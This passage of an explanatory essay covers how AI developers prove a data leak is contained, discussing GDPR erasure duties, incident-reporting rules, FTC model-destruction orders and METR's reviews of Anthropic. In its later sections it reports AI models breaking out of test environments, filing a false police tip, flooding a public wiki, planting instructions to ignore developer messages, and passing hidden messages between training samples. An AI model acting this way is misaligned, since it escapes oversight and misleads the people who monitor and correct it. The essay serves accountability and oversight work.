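Company A's receipt might read: "On 20 April we deleted the letter from our response cache and our application logs. Backups made before that date expire on 19 July. We have not checked copies held by customers." The patient could not verify the deletion herself, but she would know which copies remained and when to ask about the backups.

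## Who can require proof, and what outside reviewers get to see

Company A can decline to issue such a receipt unless somebody can require one. What it then has to prove depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose its repaired model has passed 1,000 tests without a leak, so a failure rate of up to 0.3% is still plausible. The patient would lose if she had to show that the model still leaks her letter, because she has no evidence. But the company would lose if it had to show that the model leaks the letter in fewer than one in ten million answers, because 1,000 tests are far too few to establish that.

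The standard of proof also varies. A US civil court usually asks only which side is more likely to be right, while a regulator may expect a company to rule out a risk almost completely. Neither the EU's rules nor California's set a numerical failure rate for a repaired model.

### Erasure under European privacy law

Article 5(2) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to be able to demonstrate that it complies.

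Suppose the patient lives in France. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, she can require Company A to erase her data on several grounds, including that the company processed it unlawfully. The company must act without undue delay and tell her within a month what it has done, although it can take two more months if the request is complex. It may keep data that it needs for a legal claim.

Article 19 requires Company A to tell each recipient of her data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If she asks, it must also tell her who the recipients are. If a company has made data public, Article 17 requires it to take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing the data. Company A could comply by sending notices to Company B and to known downloaders of the small model, and keeping a record of them. It would not have to prove that they deleted anything,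 although they may have their own duties.

This assumes that the weights contain her data in the legal sense, which regulators have disputed. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data. On that view, she could demand changes to Company A's training files and to the model's answers, but not to its weights.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, decided in December 2024 that whether an AI model is anonymous depends on the model. Under its Opinion 28/2024, a model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set or obtain such data through prompts, even accidentally. Regulators have to consider every means that people are reasonably likely to use to get the data. The March screenshot would make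 it very hard for Company A to call its old model anonymous.

The Opinion directs regulators to the company's documents on the repaired model, including its risk assessments and its results from tests against known attacks, such as membership inference and extraction of training text. A model that anyone can download may need more testing than one that only employees can use. If the documents do not show that the company took effective measures, a regulator may find that it failed its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a letter. This is much more demanding than waiting for the patient to show that the model leaks. But the Opinion gives no number for "insignificant", and no technical audit of unlearning can yet establish one for a large language model.

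The Opinion also covers organisations that deploy someone else's model. A hospital that buys Company A's model should make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained it on unlawfully processed data. Regulators can order a developer to erase part of a dataset. If that is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the measure is proportionate.

### Reporting incidents in the EU and California

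Other duties begin when something goes wrong, and they mostly require a prompt report.

| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the company learns of it, where feasible | The data protection authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority |
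| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour case |

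A GDPR breach report has to describe the measures the company has taken or plans to take. Company A could meet that requirement by describing its new filter, without providing evidence that the filter works.

The AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or triages emergency patients. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. Withdrawing a system means stopping further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from those organisations or putting it out of use there, which is impossible when the weights are on thousands of private machines.

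Article 73 also protects evidence. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company could therefore break the law by replacing a faulty checkpoint and deleting the old one without first informing the authorities. Market surveillance authorities can inspect documents and training data, and in some cases source code.

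The Act originally applied these high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models started in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them started in August 2026. Company A's general chatbot would more likely fall under the general-purpose duties, and only if the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The leak could then be a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

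SB 53 requires even less evidence. A report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not have to include evidence that the developer has contained the problem. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers. Such a developer could therefore be penalized for falsely claiming to have contained a dangerous capability, but a false claim about one patient's letter would fall under other laws.

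### Orders to destroy models

In several settlements, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to destroy models built on wrongly obtained data, so nobody had to decide whether unlearning had worked.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts but kept them, according to the FTC. It had also used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The FTC's 2021 order required Everalbum to delete the photos it had kept, face data it had derived without users' express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed wholly or partly from users' photos.

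In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that they had collected children's data without proper parental consent. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy algorithms derived from the data.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged customers. A 2023 settlement banned the company from using the technology for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any models made from them. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete what they had received and ask them to confirm in writing that they had done so. An order like this would make Company A contact Company B, but it could not by itself make Company B comply.

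The companies had to show compliance mainly through written statements sworn under penalty of perjury. They also had to keep records, and the FTC could request further reports and interview staff. The orders did not require an outside expert to search the companies' machines for surviving copies. Rite Aid had to hire an independent assessor, but the assessor's job was to review its information security programme. A sworn statement is better evidence than an announcement because a named person risks prosecution for lying, but that person can still be mistaken.

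Under an order like the one against Everalbum, Company A would lose both its large model and its small one because of a single batch of letters. Such an order would be out of proportion to many leaks, and a developer might fight it for years. The threat could still be useful, since it gives developers a strong reason to keep the records they would need to prove that a narrower repair worked.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

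Outside review is often voluntary, so the developer sets many of the terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on risks from its own models. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that this was right. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".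 They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

A containment claim that depends on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. If Company A's model has stopped reciting the letter only because it is bad at following instructions in Portuguese, an update that improves its Portuguese could bring the leak back.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Even so, examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have formed too favourable a view, even if every statement in it was true. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but made no redactions.

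Two weeks later, METR published a study, based on much deeper access, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

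METR used the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In both cases, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. Redaction removed most of the best evidence from the review with the best access but nothing from the lightly resourced October review, so deeper access improved METR's knowledge much more than the public's.

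Some reports are redacted less heavily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR reported that, except where marked in the text, no redactions had mattered to its conclusions. Reviews can also change what a developer publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR published its original and updated reviews and explained the differences.

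### Whether an invited reviewer can be a check

Since 15 October 2026, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's tools and systems as the company's own risk team. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they also have company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Accountants with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from its audit.

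METR's later reviews are evidence that these ties don't stop it from criticising Anthropic, but they don't address the objection about authority. METR cannot order Anthropic to withdraw a model or repeat a test, and Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

A reviewer may also find a fault without being asked to check the repair. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but that METR has not evaluated this claim. Such a review is good evidence that the problem existed, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI has solved it.

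### Incidents that came to light late

A reviewer can assess only incidents that somebody has noticed. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its wider search for break-ins by Claude had found no others as serious as the four it already knew of. On 9 October, it disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In July, one model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website.

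The two statements may be compatible, because a false tip is different from a break-in and Anthropic judged the impact of the October cases to be minimal. But someone who had taken the September result to mean there were no other problems would have been wrong. The police marked the tip as spam and called the two months it took to detect and report the case "unacceptable". A promise by Anthropic in July to report any incident within six days of finding it would have made no difference while nobody knew about the tip.

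Outsiders sometimes find an incident first. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The researchers could find the posts only because the agents had written on a public website. Outsiders would have had no evidence of a similar incident inside OpenAI's own network.

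OpenAI published the framework on 16 September, with six incident reports. As Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe it, any employee can flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams, who put it on one of three tracks:

- OpenAI will publicly report a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days.
- It will report one that needs a minor investigation within 12 business days.
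- Larger investigations, which will generally be complex cases involving third parties, will take longer.

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if they are overruled.

The six reports are unusually specific. In one, an unreleased model inserted instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer, and OpenAI counted 27 affected summaries. In another, models used an internal software repository to pass messages between separate training samples. The count gives later investigators a starting point that a general statement about "unexpected behaviour" would not.

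OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the behaviour as observed over the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about 11 months before publication. Some of the behaviour may therefore have gone unnoticed for months. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on. It covers models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. A model that recites a discharge letter does none of these, so Company A could adopt the same framework without committing to report the leak.

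### How much auditors and the public should see

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks that verifying them is not yet the main problem, and that outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, in addition to their verdicts.

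Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Competing companies could copy one another's safety methods, which are hard for them to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists who do not profit from faster development could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Cotra accepts that publication has limits. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

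Some evidence suggests that access helps even before a reviewer reaches a conclusion. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR. It has also released a transcript of one incident so that others can build on its analysis. AISI published an independent report alongside Anthropic's assessment of Claude's behaviour in AISI's hacking exercise, so readers could compare the two.

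Developers have good reasons to limit access, though. A detailed account of how a company trains or monitors its models could help its rivals, and if AI is already advancing too fast, speeding up every developer could also make the world less safe. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and outsiders who see only the redaction would struggle to tell the difference.

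Security is another reason to limit outside access. If an auditor publishes a working way around a filter before the developer has fixed it, attackers can use it, and each additional person with access to the weights adds a possible route to theft. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes reducing the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Giving outsiders the same access as employees works against that effort, even if the benefit is worth the risk.

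Wider access can also harm the people whose data is involved. An unlearning audit can compromise privacy, and an auditor searching Company A's logs for the letter could read other users' conversations.

These reasons mostly support controlling how auditors work. Company A could let them search its logs on its own machines, allow them to export only counts, and record every search. A small group could see the filter rules, while the public report described them in general terms. If Company A redacted anything, the auditors could state whether the redactions had affected their conclusions, as METR did.

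Competition is also a weaker reason to withhold evidence about containment than evidence about research. A rival could learn a lot from evidence about how Anthropic speeds up its experiments, but very little from how often Company A's old and repaired models leaked a letter in tests. Developers should therefore be able to publish most such test results. The clearer exceptions are exact attack prompts and patients' details.

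### What a containment report would contain

Developers already publish some of the necessary material. In its August post, Anthropic lists the repairs it made after Claude's break-ins, and admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence and had reviewed only a sample of transcripts from many evaluations. It also describes a new program that detects and blocks attempts to escape a test environment. But readers need measurements, not just a list of repairs, to tell whether the problem has become rarer. To judge the new program, for example, they would need to know how many escape attempts it catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

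A useful report on Company A's leak would contain:

- the containment claim, with its rate, places, kinds of use and date, and a definition of what counts as a leak;
- a timeline showing when the leak began, when the company learned of it, and when each change reached each product;
- the suspected cause, the evidence for it, and whether the company has preserved the faulty checkpoint for investigators;
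- the number and type of tests, the results for both the old and the repaired model, and the share of known leaks that the detector missed;
- the method of repair, such as filtering, unlearning or retraining, and the results of any relearning tests;
- the descendants, students and stored copies that the company knows about, whom it has warned, and who has replied;
- the names of the outside reviewers, who paid them, what access they had and for how long, and what they could not publish;
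- the places nobody has checked, and the events that would require new tests, such as a model update or a new report of a leak.

The company should also keep a fuller version for regulators, with the held-out prompts, the deletion records and the names of the customers it contacted. A senior employee could sign it under penalty of perjury, as in the FTC's cases. The patient would need a shorter version in plain language that tells her who received her letter, what the company has deleted and whom to contact if the letter appears again.

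Company A could write most of this within a few weeks, before it knew the cause or had finished testing. It should publish that early version with the gaps marked, because a hospital using the small model needs a warning long before the investigation ends. It should also date each revision.
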